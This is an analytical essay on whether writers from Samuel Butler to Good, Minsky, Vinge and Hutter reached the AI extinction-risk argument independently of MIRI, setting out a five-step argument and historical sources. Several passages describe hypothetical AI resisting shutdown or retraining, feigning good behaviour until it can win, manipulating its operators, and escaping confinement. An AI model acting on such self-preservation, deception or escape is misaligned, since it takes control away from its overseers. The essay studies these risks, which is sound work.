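# Have Outside Experts Reached the Case for AI Risk on Their Own, and Why Did the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Arguments Spread Slowly?

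## What is the argument, and what would count as reaching it independently?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI will cause human extinction or permanently deprive humanity of most of its future. The worry is about superintelligence, an AI much more capable than the best humans at nearly every mental task. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit in Berkeley, California, has warned of this danger since the early 2000s, and some of the most cited scientists in AI now share a version of the worry. Whether they reached it on their own matters for weighing the argument, because we would expect able scientists to find the reasoning unaided if it is sound and not especially hard. If nearly everyone who accepts it got it from a handful of writers, that might be a reason for doubt.

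### MIRI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, founded the institute in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to a strategy update (MIRI 2024), the founders wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, which is close to the opposite of the institute's present aim, because they assumed that greater intelligence entails greater morality. Yudkowsky then looked into what he called the "Friendly AI" problem and decided that the assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to that problem. Researchers now call it alignment, which means making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend. The institute announced its new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in January 2013 (MIRI 2013). Singularity University had acquired its conference, the Singularity Summit, and the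 two organisations wanted to stop people confusing them.

MIRI spent most of the following years on technical research. At the end of 2020 Nate Soares, then its director, wrote that the research push begun in 2017 had largely failed, and by the 2024 update the institute was putting policy and public communication first. It wants the major governments to agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people understand such systems far better. In the update, MIRI warned that rushing ahead "will very likely cause human extinction". In *The Problem* (2025), a longer public statement of its case, it wrote that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like the field's current understanding or methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction".

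### The five steps

MIRI and others have put the case in many forms. Most of them share this chain, which amounts to the risk argument:

1. Machines can come to surpass people at nearly every mental task.
2. High intelligence does not by itself bring humane goals.
3. Most goals give a capable agent reason to gain resources and to resist shutdown.
4. Nobody knows how to instil the intended goals reliably.
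5. So anyone who builds superintelligence runs a serious danger of losing control of it, with catastrophic results.

For the first step, MIRI reasons from human evolution. A fairly small set of adaptations separates humans from chimpanzees, and it let people learn theoretical physics, software engineering and heart surgery without evolving a separate mental module for each. In *Why AI Safety?*, MIRI says it expects machines to acquire this general problem-solving ability, perhaps without resembling people in any other way. There is also no obvious reason for progress to stop at the human level. *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero, which was given only the rules of go, chess or shogi and became superhuman at each within 24 hours of practice. Because board games are a narrow field, AlphaZero is better evidence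 that machines can pass the human level than that they can acquire general ability. Large language models are better evidence of general ability. Burden et al. (2023), in their history of the field, *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, already counted them as the first kind of system to approach general purpose.

Many versions of the argument add an intelligence explosion, which Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) describe as a chain of events leading fairly rapidly from human-level AI to systems far beyond it. A fast transition would leave people less time to notice mistakes. The five steps do not require a fast transition, so a person can reject the intelligence explosion and still accept the argument.

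The second step is that any level of intelligence is compatible with any goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this claim its usual name, the orthogonality thesis. He uses "intelligence" to mean something like skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to achieve ends. His standard example is a superintelligent machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The machine might understand that nobody wants the Earth converted into a paperclip factory. That understanding would help it predict what people will do, but nothing in its goal would make it care what they want. The thesis is only about what is possible, so it doesn't show that any machine will have bad goals. But it removes the reassurance that a machine would have good goals simply because it was intelligent. MIRI's founders built their institute on that reassurance. In 2000 Yudkowsky accepted the first step,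 denied the second, and concluded that the world needed superintelligence quickly.

Instrumental convergence, the third step, goes back in this form to the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, who proposed that goal-seeking systems would develop certain "drives" whatever their goals. A machine has reason to preserve itself, because it cannot achieve anything once it no longer exists. It also has reason to acquire resources, improve itself and prevent changes to its goal. Burden et al. retell Bostrom's argument that giving the machine a modest task would not remove these incentives. Suppose it is to make one million paperclips and then switch itself off. It can never be quite certain that it has made a million, because it might have miscounted or its hardware might have failed. Each recount raises the probability of success a little, so the machine has an incentive to turn the planet into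 equipment for counting paperclips.

That example depends heavily on the machine being an agent that maximises the expected value of some score. Burden et al. point out that people do not obviously behave like this, so human-level intelligence does not require it. They leave open whether superintelligence would. A machine that only had to be 99 per cent sure of making its million paperclips would have much less use for the planet. It would still have a reason to stop people from switching it off at half a million, so the objection weakens this step of the argument but does not remove it.

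A shutdown button illustrates the fourth step, the lack of a reliable way to instil goals. Soares and colleagues asked what value a score-maximising machine should place on letting people press the button, and found that no setting works well. In a made-up example, the machine's ordinary work has an expected score of 10. If shutdown scores less than that, the machine does better by keeping people away from the button, and if it scores more, by alarming them into pressing it. Setting shutdown at exactly 10 also fails, because it can make a reckless plan score higher than the ordinary work. Suppose a plan has a 1% chance of scoring 100 and otherwise ruins the work and scores zero. Without a button, its expected score is 1, well below the ordinary work's 10. With a button, the machine can provoke a shutdown whenever the plan fails and score 10 instead of zero. The plan's expected score is then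 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9, which is higher than the ordinary work's.

Engineers today train their systems on data and feedback rather than writing out a table of scores, so the puzzle does not apply directly. But the fourth step is a weaker claim than what the puzzle shows. It holds as long as nobody has a method they have good reason to trust on a machine more capable than the people testing it.

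The fifth step combines the others. A company might let a superintelligent system run its laboratories and data centres, and after a year the staff might notice it steering the work toward something they never asked for. To correct it, they would have to retrain it or turn it off. The system would have reason to prevent both, and it would be better at planning than they are. It may also have foreseen the confrontation and behaved well until it could win. If its goals leave no room for human welfare, everyone could lose control of it, not just the staff.

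### Serious danger and near-certainty

It is easy to slide from this argument to MIRI's own view, which is a good deal stronger. The strong conclusion is that catastrophe is close to certain if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. Some arithmetic shows the distance. Someone who thinks each of the first four steps 80 per cent likely, granted the steps before it, gives the four together about 41 per cent. That is an alarming number for the premises of an argument about extinction, and it is nowhere near certainty. To get the four together to 95 per cent, the average step has to stand at nearly 99 per cent, and loss of control must then almost always end in disaster. (Other routes to catastrophe would push the total up, so the product is only the contribution of this chain.)

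The argument depends most on an extra premise, that nobody will solve the problem in the fourth step in time. MIRI's grounds for this in 2024 were that technical understanding fell vastly short of what the task seemed to require and that nobody, including MIRI, had made much progress. Readers have raised two objections that are compatible with all five steps. One replied to MIRI's 2024 update that perhaps ten to twenty people had ever tried original approaches, many of them with similar intellectual backgrounds, so their failures are weak evidence about whether the problem can be solved. That seems right, though it is also no reason to expect a solution by any particular date. The other, commenting on *The Problem* at LessWrong, a web forum where much of this debate takes place, argued that three years of working with nearly human-level systems would make an AI takeover look about a third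 as likely.

In 2023 hundreds of AI scientists and public figures signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Someone who thinks catastrophe fairly improbable, say 5 per cent likely, could sign it. Signing therefore doesn't show that a person accepts the strong conclusion, and people who doubt that conclusion may still accept the risk argument.

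### Finding an argument and hearing it

In this report, independent derivation means reaching the risk argument, or most of its steps, without having met it in someone else's work. Transmission means reaching the conclusion through another person's book, talk, paper or conversation. People who learn an argument this way can still evaluate it critically. A mathematician who reads a proof and finds no error gives the rest of us some reason to believe the theorem. But the mathematician's agreement is little evidence of how easily others would have found the proof, and readers who share a blind spot with the author may all miss the same mistake.

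Sociologists have studied independent discovery for about a century. In the central text, *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (1961), Robert Merton argued that scientific discoveries are normally made by several people who do not know of one another's work. He called these discoveries multiples, and thought that singletons, which only one person ever made, are the ones that need a special explanation. Natural selection is the classic multiple. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace each arrived at it, and the historian John Hedley Brooke likens the result to a photo-finish. Merton would have expected somebody else to discover it if neither man had lived. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he observed that writers had been rediscovering the idea of multiples itself for centuries.

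If Merton is right, a sound argument about AI should have had several independent discoverers. But he thought discoveries become nearly inevitable only once the necessary knowledge has accumulated and enough investigators have turned their attention to the problem, and nobody knows how many are enough. A small number of discoverers should lower our confidence in the argument more if thousands of people worked on the problem than if hardly anyone did, and lists of multiple discoveries usually omit those who tried and failed. Merton also allowed that scientists have sometimes reached errors independently.

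All of this is hard to apply because few discoverers work in isolation. Whitty (2014), in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*, gathers cases with very different degrees of contact. Jacob Bernoulli in Switzerland and Takakazu Seki in Japan both found what we now call the Bernoulli numbers. Their work appeared posthumously, in 1713 and 1712 respectively, and the scholars who looked for contact between the two mathematical cultures concluded that the discoveries were independent. The co-discoverers of a theorem in algebra named after Joseph Wedderburn, however, were in close touch and for a time worked at the same institution. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing fall in between, because both started from Kurt Gödel's results on the limits of formal proof but each recast them in a framework of his own.

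Even people who have never read each other may have picked up the same hints. The physicist P. J. E. Peebles (2024), in *The Physicists' Philosophy of Physics*, describes how half-formed ideas spread through a scientific community as gossip, in casual remarks, gestures and "even what is not said", until they reach someone prepared to act on them. That person may sincerely not remember a source. Merton argued more broadly that scientists far apart respond to much the same social and intellectual forces, and that the scientist who works in isolation, like Robinson Crusoe, is a figment.

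Some statistical evidence supports this. If many scientists each had a small and separate chance of making a given discovery, the number of discoverers would follow a Poisson distribution. With an average of one discoverer, five or more would turn up only about once in 270 cases. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, compared that pattern with four collections of multiple discoveries, including Merton's own 264 cases, and found far more large groups than it predicts. They conclude that multiple discoveries are not independent. That inference is somewhat hasty, since the same excess would appear if some ideas were riper for discovery than others, even if the discoverers never had any contact. But the discoverers would still share the conditions that made the idea ripe, so on either reading they have a common cause, and independence is a matter of degree.

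For each person in the following sections, four things are worth recording instead of a simple yes or no: when they stated the worry, any known earlier exposure to it, which of the five steps they stated, and how likely they thought catastrophe was. These are working criteria for this question, not Merton's, and another writer might reasonably choose different ones.

Anyone who made the argument before 2000 could not have learned it from MIRI, but they may have had other sources. *Frankenstein* and Isaac Asimov's robot stories had long since popularized the idea that creations might turn on their makers. Someone may also have had the idea well before the earliest record of it. Merton gives the example of Henry Cavendish, who made many discoveries that nobody knew about until others had made them again. A University of Turku blogger discusses this example in *Classics in Historiography of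 Science*.

Exposure is harder to establish, and scientists' own accounts of it are not fully reliable. Science rewards originality, and Merton found that this biases what scientists and their biographers say about who was first. He found one biography of the neurologist Jean-Martin Charcot that includes a eulogy saying Charcot never thought of claiming priority, but about thirty pages later has him insisting that he was the first to recognise a form of goitre. A scientist who names an earlier influence is more credible, because the admission weakens their own claim to originality. When there is no evidence of exposure either way, the fair entry is "unknown".

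The steps need separate entries because people who seem to have found the same thing have often found different parts of it. Whitty quotes the historian Thomas Kuhn, who doubted that the several discoverers of energy conservation had discovered one thing. Kuhn saw instead the rapid and disorderly appearance of the elements from which others soon put the theory together. The same confusion can easily arise with AI. The futurist Ray Kurzweil confidently predicted machine intelligence beyond the human level, with a date of 2045 for the great transition, but remained optimistic about keeping it under control. He accepted the first step without deriving the risk argument. Someone who fears that a dictator will misuse AI, or that machines will take everyone's job, hasn't derived it either, because those are different worries reached by different reasoning.

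Many people never gave a probability, and the numbers people offer in interviews are seldom calculated, but they are still worth having. For example, a scientist who worked out all five steps alone and puts the chance of catastrophe at one in ten has independently derived the risk argument but disagrees with MIRI about the strong conclusion.

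## Who reached the conclusion before MIRI existed?

The worry is much older than computers. Luke Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) is a timeline of the ideas behind it from 1863 to 1993, seven years before MIRI was founded. Muehlhauser, who ran the institute at the time, said he hoped the history would reduce hero worship and help readers judge how often others reach these conclusions on their own. The timeline is not well suited to the second purpose. It lists an idea only where it first appears, so it would leave out someone who thought of the same idea independently forty years later. And someone who added a new idea may have read all the earlier writers. We therefore need to check what each writer argued and whom they had read.

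### Machines as a rival species

In June 1863 Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer in New Zealand and later a novelist, published a letter in a Christchurch newspaper. "Darwin among the Machines" applied Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, then less than four years old, to machinery. Butler argued that people keep improving their machines and giving them more power to regulate themselves, so that "in the course of ages we shall find ourselves the inferior race". He proposed destroying every machine to prevent this.

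Butler took the first step of the argument, that machines can surpass people, and he also predicted a loss of control. In his account, machines gain the upper hand because people depend on them and keep tending them, regardless of what the machines want. Muehlhauser classifies the letter as being about existential risk, which makes it sound grimmer than it is. Butler expected man to become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man, and thought man would probably be better off that way. It is also hard to tell how seriously he meant it. In 1865 he published a second piece in the same newspaper that treated machines as extra limbs of the human body. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), he returned to the first idea and described a people who had destroyed their machines out of fear.

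Butler was not quite the first to raise this worry. In 1847 R. Thornton, who edited an American religious magazine, wondered in print whether calculating machines might one day correct their own defects and produce ideas beyond human understanding. But Butler is unlikely to have seen that, and the only influence he names is Darwin, from whom he took the theory of evolution but not the worry about machines. His is about as clear a case of independent discovery as the record offers, though he found only the beginning and end of the argument, not the steps between them.

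George Eliot's case is less clear. In her last book, *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879), the narrator, Theophrastus, argues about machines with an optimistic friend called Trost. The LessWrong post *AI Doomerism in 1879* reprints the chapter. Theophrastus has seen a device at the Bank of England that weighs gold coins and rejects the light ones. He has also heard of a machine that draws correct conclusions, and he expects somebody to improve it into one that finds true premises. Trost replies that machines are only extensions of the human body, which is Butler's position of 1865, and that they need people to build them, feed them and read their results. Theophrastus answers that if machines improve as Trost hopes and need less and less tending, they might eventually supply, repair and reproduce themselves, and natural selection "must drive men altogether out of the field". By then,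 people would have been declining for a long time because they had nothing to do.

Eliot saw that machines could displace people without malice, and even without consciousness. In her imagined parliament of machines, one member discharges a powerful current at another "entirely without animosity". She also remarks that every new device brings into play more conditions than its inventor foresaw, which points toward the fourth step, the lack of a reliable way to instil goals. But her machines have no goals for an inventor to get wrong, and they displace people through natural selection alone.

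George Eliot may well have had sources for her chapter "Shadows of the Coming Race" (1879). Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* had been in print for seven years, and the chapter's title echoes Edward Bulwer-Lytton's novel *The Coming Race* (1871). When Trost demands to know whose premises these are, Theophrastus, the narrator, says they seem to be "flying about in the air with other germs". Eliot's exposure to earlier versions of the argument is best recorded as unknown.

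Readers of the post disagreed about what such an early anticipation shows. One argued that if somebody could foresee the core concern in 1879, it cannot depend deeply on the technical details of modern machine learning, and that something more abstract probably persuades people that catastrophe is more likely than not. Another answered that Leonardo da Vinci's belief in flying machines is no evidence about whether the Wright brothers relied on aerodynamics. On this view, the idea that something smarter might displace us is simple and anyone should consider it possible, and technical knowledge then raises or lowers its probability. The second reader seems right about the first step and the conclusion, which Eliot could reach by looking at a coin-weighing machine. The first reader has a point about people whose estimates were already very high before they knew anything about modern systems.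 Eliot could not have had an informed view on whether engineers can reliably give a machine the goals they intend, because nobody had tried yet.

Between Eliot and the first electronic computers, dramatists and novelists did the most to develop the idea. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921) has robots that kill every human but one. Jack Williamson's novelette *With Folded Hands* (1947), published before any AI research programme existed, is more instructive. Its machines follow a directive to serve and obey people and guard them from harm, and they carry it out by interfering in every part of human life and lobotomising those who resist. The story illustrates the fourth step, because the machines cause a disaster by faithfully pursuing the goal their makers gave them.

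### Turing, Wiener and Good

In a 1951 lecture, Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid much of the groundwork of computer science, described how a machine might learn from experience. He then said that machine thinking would probably "not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage we should expect the machines to take control. Muehlhauser ends his quotation there, but Turing added in the same sentence that this would happen in the way mentioned in Butler's *Erewhon*.

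Turing's reference to Butler means that he did not reach the conclusion independently, although almost ninety years and a very different training separated them. His own contribution was a technical reason to take the first step seriously. In a BBC talk the same year, he considered keeping the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, and thought that people should still feel greatly humbled as a species. He did not explain why machines would seek control or ask whether people could give them suitable goals.

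The mathematician John von Neumann had come close to a different part of the argument, the intelligence explosion, in lectures of 1948 and 1949. He said that a simple machine can build only machines simpler than itself, but that above a certain level of complexity, each machine can produce others more complex than itself, a process that "can become explosive". Muehlhauser reasonably treats this as a near miss. Von Neumann was describing what machines can do, and he gave no warning about it.

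Muehlhauser's timeline leaves out Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The omission is serious because Wiener stated the middle of the argument better than anyone else of his time. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* in 1960, he started from programs that learn, such as Arthur Samuel's draughts player, which had learned to beat him. He argued that such a machine can go beyond its designer's understanding, and can act so quickly that the damage is done before people see what is wrong. If we cannot interfere once the machine has started, he wrote, we had better be sure that the purpose we put into it is "the purpose which we really desire" and not an imitation of it.

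Wiener explained the danger with old stories about wishes. In W. W. Jacobs's *The Monkey's Paw*, a couple wish for two hundred pounds and get it as compensation for their son's death. Wiener thought a machine would take requests as literally as the paw does. This comes close to saying that a machine's skill at pursuing a goal does nothing to improve the goal.

Wiener's argument required only that machines be fast, not superintelligent, which makes it more robust than later ones in one respect. It is weaker in another because speed alone does not make a machine work to stay switched on, and he had no equivalent of the third step, the claim that most goals give an agent reason to gain resources and resist shutdown. He had discussed his ideas with Turing in 1947, but the emphasis on badly chosen purposes seems to be Wiener's own. He drafted the core of the warning in 1949, two years before Turing's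 lecture, in an essay for the *New York Times* that the newspaper did not print until 2013. There he wrote that every degree of independence we give a machine is a degree of possible defiance of our wishes.

Samuel published a refutation in *Science* a few months after Wiener's article. He argued that a machine is not a genie, has no will, and produces nothing that people have not put into it. When a reader commented under Muehlhauser's timeline that he had picked out the believers and ignored the sceptics, Muehlhauser asked who had criticised these ideas before 1993. Samuel had criticised them, and he wrote the program that Wiener used as evidence. But his objection does not really answer Wiener's point, because people in the wish stories also get only what somebody asked for.

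I. J. Good, a British statistician, came nearer to the complete argument than anyone before him. During the Second World War he worked under Turing breaking German naval codes, and the two discussed machine intelligence. In a 1959 lecture, Good described what he later called the intelligence explosion, in which a machine good enough at design will design a better machine, which will then design a better one still. He said the result could be Utopia or "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing was to "give them the aim of serving human beings".

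That advice implies the second step, since nobody would need to give a machine a benevolent aim if intelligence supplied one. Good set out the explosion more carefully in his best-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the first such machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, "provided that the machine is docile enough to tell us how to ...". That proviso contains the whole fourth step, and Good did not say how to satisfy it. He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

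By 1970 Good had thought harder about control. Others, including Turing in 1951, had suggested being ready to switch off the power. Good replied that the machine could recommend its own operators, choosing older men who would not worry about losing their jobs and suggesting that they be well paid. It could then replace them with robots. It could also have its opponents ridiculed and, if that failed, imprisoned or executed. He concluded that people must watch the machine's motivation, as they should with politicians. He called for an association to study the subject and hoped that the safeguards would be thoroughly discussed by 1980.

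This comes very close to the third step, but Good doesn't explain why we should expect a machine to resist being switched off. He treats resistance as a scenario that a careful person should prepare for. Omohundro (2008) supplied the general reason in his account of the drives that goal-seeking systems share, in which resistance follows from having almost any goal.

Good also never settled on how dangerous the enterprise was. In 1982 he observed that 2,500 years of work had not solved the philosophical problems that stand in the way of an ethical machine, and suggested that people might build an ultraintelligent machine first and ask it for the answers. This resembles Yudkowsky's plan of 2000 and carries the same risk, because somebody has to control the machine before its answers are of any use. According to James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention* (2013), Good later changed his mind. In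 an autobiographical note of 1998 he wrote that "survival" in the opening line of the 1965 paper should probably read "extinction", because international competition would prevent people from stopping the machines from taking over.

### From Colossus to the Singularity

Good's readers passed his ideas on. Julius Lukasiewicz wrote in 1974 that human survival might depend on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, or that the machine might make the human race redundant. The first claim is Good's opening line with "may" added, so Lukasiewicz does not count as an independent discoverer, though he has his own entry in the timeline.

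Others argued from politics. Muehlhauser quotes a 1966 book by a writer named Cade, who argued that any nation able to build a superhuman machine would want to use it to decide national policy. Restricting what the machine knows would make it less useful, but leaders who don't restrict it have in effect handed it the country. A nation that holds back will lose to one that doesn't, so some nation eventually surrenders control. Dennis Feltham Jones's novel *Colossus*, from the same year, tells a similar story about the United States and the Soviet Union. The argument doesn't depend on machines' goals, because competition gives governments a reason to hand over power voluntarily.

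Fiction also reached the third step first, if a plot can count as reaching it. In Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), a program that spreads between computers learns to improve its own intelligence, acquires resources, and fakes its own death so it can grow in secret before turning on people. But the third step is that most capable agents would have reason to behave this way, whatever their goals, and a story about one such program cannot establish that.

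Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), made nearly all the parts of the argument. In his 1984 afterword to *True Names*, a novella by the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, he warned about programs that work out for themselves how to satisfy our wishes, and above all about goal-seeking programs that keep making themselves more powerful. He wrote that a slight accident of careless design could lead such machines to put their goals ahead of ours. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook also credits him with a story about a machine that sets out to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and takes over the Earth's resources to build more computers for the job. The story shows how a harmless goal can lead a machine to seize resources, an idea that Bostrom's paperclip example made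 well known twenty or more years later.

Minsky is not a fully independent case either, because in the afterword he named as sources Williamson's *With Folded Hands*, *Colossus*, and HAL, the murderous computer in Arthur C. Clarke's *2001*. He also does not seem to have been very frightened. In 1994 he answered the question of whether robots will inherit the Earth with "Yes, but they will be our children", which puts him among the researchers who could welcome replacement.

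There is much less evidence about Edward Fredkin, Minsky's colleague at MIT. A LessWrong commenter recalled British press rumours that Margaret Thatcher had watched him say on a late-night science programme that machines would soon surpass us and might, if we were lucky, find us interesting enough to keep as pets. If the account is accurate, Fredkin accepted the first step and expected a loss of control, but it doesn't explain how he reached those views.

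Ray Solomonoff, who attended the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that gave AI its name, turned the explosion into a mathematical model in 1985. In a simplified version, human researchers take four years to double the available computing power, and AI researchers running on those computers then work twice as fast. The next doubling takes two years and the one after that takes one. The total time is 4 + 2 + 1 + ½ + … years, which never exceeds eight however many doublings there are. Solomonoff called the moment when the curve runs off to infinity the "infinity point". Physical limits would stop the growth well before then, but a great deal could happen first. He stressed the social shock of a century's worth of inventions arriving in a very short time. He developed the first step of the argument further than anybody else and mostly left the rest alone. His paper came out twenty years after Good's,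 so he may not have thought of the explosion independently.

The roboticist Hans Moravec did expect people to lose to machines. In *Mind Children* (1988) he wrote that intelligent machines threaten our existence, and that even machines only as clever as humans would have enormous advantages in competition with us. He wanted to build them anyway, arguing that a lethal virus, an asteroid or the dying sun will sooner or later destroy any culture that stands still, while one that grows fast enough has some chance of surviving forever. In *Robot* (1999) he described tame local machines that support humanity for an era, until competitive minds that have escaped control devour it. His reasoning is closer to Butler's than to MIRI's, because the danger comes from competition rather than from the badly specified goals in the five steps. A solution to the fourth step would therefore not reassure him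 much, since tame machines could still lose to wild ones.

Vinge combined these ideas in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and the end of the human era shortly afterwards, and he listed physical extinction among the possibilities. His best argument was about confinement. He compared a confined machine to a person locked in a house with limited access to the outside, whose captors think a million times more slowly. Five years for the prisoner would be like about two and a half minutes for the captors. Vinge had little doubt that over a few years the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to escape. He also doubted that built-in rules would help, because rules strict enough to work would make a machine less capable than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals.

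Vinge quoted Good's 1965 paper at length and complained that Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, first met the idea of a technological singularity in Vinge's writing. The documented line of influence therefore runs from Butler to Turing, then through wartime conversations to Good, then to Vinge and Yudkowsky. Several of the best-known precursors are better described as influences on MIRI than as independent support for its conclusion.

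Part of the record from the 1990s is also hard to recover. A mailing list for extropians, people enthusiastic about using technology to overcome human limits, started in 1991 and hosted hundreds of discussions whose ideas Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others later developed in public. According to Muehlhauser, the members had agreed to keep the early discussions private. Somebody on the list may well have worked out the whole chain before 2000, but it would be very hard to separate their own reasoning from what other members had told them.

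### Was it one visionary?

Around 2012, a critic on LessWrong objected to the argument for AI risk because so few people had made it. The critic wrote that true insights about a real doomsday were incredibly unlikely to come from a single visionary, Yudkowsky, who had done so little earlier work that anyone could grade unambiguously.

Carl Shulman, a research fellow at the institute, replied that this got the history wrong. Moravec and Minsky had predicted the eclipse of humanity long before Yudkowsky, Vinge had discussed the risk at length, and Good had raised both the risk and the idea of an intelligence explosion. Shulman also named several later figures, including Omohundro and the AI researchers Marcus Hutter, Jürgen Schmidhuber and Kevin Warwick. He wrote that Yudkowsky had spent more time on the subject than any of them and had more unusual conclusions, but that the basic ideas were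 common enough that many people, including experts, had reached them independently.

Another commenter objected that this was a handful of names, that their practical accomplishments were slight, and that most AI researchers would consider them dreamers. The remark about accomplishments is unfair, since Good did substantial wartime and statistical work and Schmidhuber did important work on neural networks. But the person who pointed this out agreed that such researchers were a small percentage of the field. Shulman answered that he had listed only people with publications on the subject, and that counting oral statements would add many more. The critic then noted that the most impressive people on the list were also the earliest. Shulman thought there was some truth to that too, and attributed it to general disappointment with progress in AI.

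His larger concession was that the people he had cited would give much lower odds of catastrophe from human-level AI than Yudkowsky did. He said the same was true of himself and of most people at the institute, and he rejected the idea that anyone could know that an ordinary AI project would almost certainly end in doom. So in 2012, the belief that doom was almost certain was a minority view even inside the organisation now known for it. The precursors support the claim that serious people saw a danger, but they give almost no support to the claim that catastrophe is nearly certain.

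Shulman's answer refutes the critic's claim that the danger was one man's insight. The word "independently" is harder to defend, as Hutter's case shows. The critic suspected that Shulman had misrepresented Hutter, so another commenter looked up one of Hutter's lectures and found a slide headed "What If We Do Succeed?". On it, Hutter warns that success in AI might mean the end of the human race. He argues that a machine that surpasses human intelligence can design even smarter machines, leading to an intelligence explosion beyond which prediction is impossible. The two alternatives he gives are keeping the machines under control or merging with them.

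Shulman was therefore right that Hutter had written about extinction. But Hutter attributes the idea of AI systems as our "mind children" to Moravec, the design of smarter machines to Good, and the limit on prediction to Vinge. The heading also matches a section of Russell and Norvig's textbook. These citations show that Hutter had met the argument by the time he stated it, though he may have had the thought before he read the others, since a careful lecturer cites earlier work either way. He claims no originality, so his case counts as transmission.

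In a later paper, Hutter gave a further reason of his own for the conclusion. He considered a world of computers that turns more and more matter into computing machinery. Outsiders would compete with it for resources and, being less intelligent, could only flee, until it expanded too fast to escape. This argument covers part of the third step. But Hutter had first learned the conclusion from Good, Moravec and Vinge, so listing him as an independent discoverer would count them twice.

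### How much of the chain each writer had

Sorting the early writers by the five steps takes some judgement, especially about what a writer implied but didn't state. Step 5 counts as clear only if the writer foresaw a catastrophe, and as partial if they foresaw just a loss of control. Fredkin is left out because the evidence about him is hearsay.

| Writer | Clear | Partial or implied | Known earlier influence |
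|---|---|---|---|
| Butler, 1863 | 1 | 5 | Darwin, for evolution only |
| Eliot, 1879 | 1, 5 | 4 | Unknown |
| Turing, 1951 | 1 | 5 | Butler |
| Wiener, 1949–1960 | 4 | 1, 2, 5 | Stories about wishes; talks with Turing |
| Good, 1959–1970 | 1, 5 | 2, 3, 4 | Turing; science fiction |
| Minsky, 1984 and later | 1, 5 | 2, 3, 4 | Williamson, Jones, Clarke |
| Solomonoff, 1985 | 1 | – | Unknown |
| Moravec, 1988–1999 | 1, 5 | 3 | Unknown |
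| Vinge, 1993 | 1, 5 | 2, 3, 4 | Good |

Almost none of them said how likely they thought catastrophe was. Good made a prediction in his 1998 note but gave no probability, and Moravec expected machines to replace us eventually but didn't consider that a reason to stop building them.

Writers as varied as a sheep farmer and a codebreaker repeatedly reached the first step and some version of the conclusion. Nobody in the table states the second or third step as a general claim, though those steps turn a fear of clever machines into an argument about what such machines would do. Only Good, Minsky and Vinge touch on all five steps, and each had demonstrably met the worry in somebody else's work. Butler and Wiener have the best claims to independence, but Butler had only the beginning and end of the argument, and Wiener had only the middle. Wiener could count as an independent discoverer of most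 of the steps if partial statements are accepted, but on a strict reading no known writer before 2000 qualifies.

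## Did today's leading AI researchers reach it on their own?

### Twelve names

The best-known list of worried AI researchers dates from 2015, when the psychiatrist Scott Alexander published *AI Researchers On AI Risk* on his blog, Slate Star Codex. Journalists had been writing that Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates feared AI while the people who built it knew better. Alexander replied with a list of twelve eminent researchers, from the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell back to Turing and Good. The list worked as a rebuttal, but it's much weaker as evidence that twelve people had worked out the argument.

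Researchers qualified for the list if they had made several strong statements about a near-term singularity "and/or" extreme risk. Moravec therefore qualified even though he looked forward to robots as our heirs. So did Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, who said in a talk that future AIs "will not be under our control" and has since argued that people should accept succession by machines and plan for it. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who had called Russell's concerns reasonable, also qualified, but by 2023 he was telling the *Guardian* that people should not fear the rise of AI.

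Alexander also didn't ask where anyone had got the idea, though you can often tell from his quotations. The roboticist Andrew Davison cites one of Kurzweil's books, along with progress in his own field. David McAllester, a machine-learning theorist, writes about "friendly AI", which is Yudkowsky's phrase. Of the living researchers on the list, Omohundro has the best claim to have added a step to the argument, but he cites Yudkowsky in the passage Alexander quotes. The list therefore shows how many able people found the argument credible, perhaps after hearing it from somebody else. Finding out how many reached it on their own requires checking each person individually.

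The list is also dated in another way. Alexander agreed with the sceptics that there was no obvious path to human-level AI and that anyone demanding a ban on AI research was an idiot. He said the leaders of the AI risk movement agreed, but at least one group in the movement, MIRI, now wants a halt.

### Russell's question

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell traces his interest to David Lodge's comic novel *Small World*, in which a young literary theorist confuses a panel of eminent rivals by asking what follows if everyone agrees with them. Russell realized that one could similarly ask the leaders of AI what happens if they succeed. He and Peter Norvig ended the first edition of their AI textbook, published in 1995, with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?", which mentioned possible good and bad outcomes but reached no firm conclusion.

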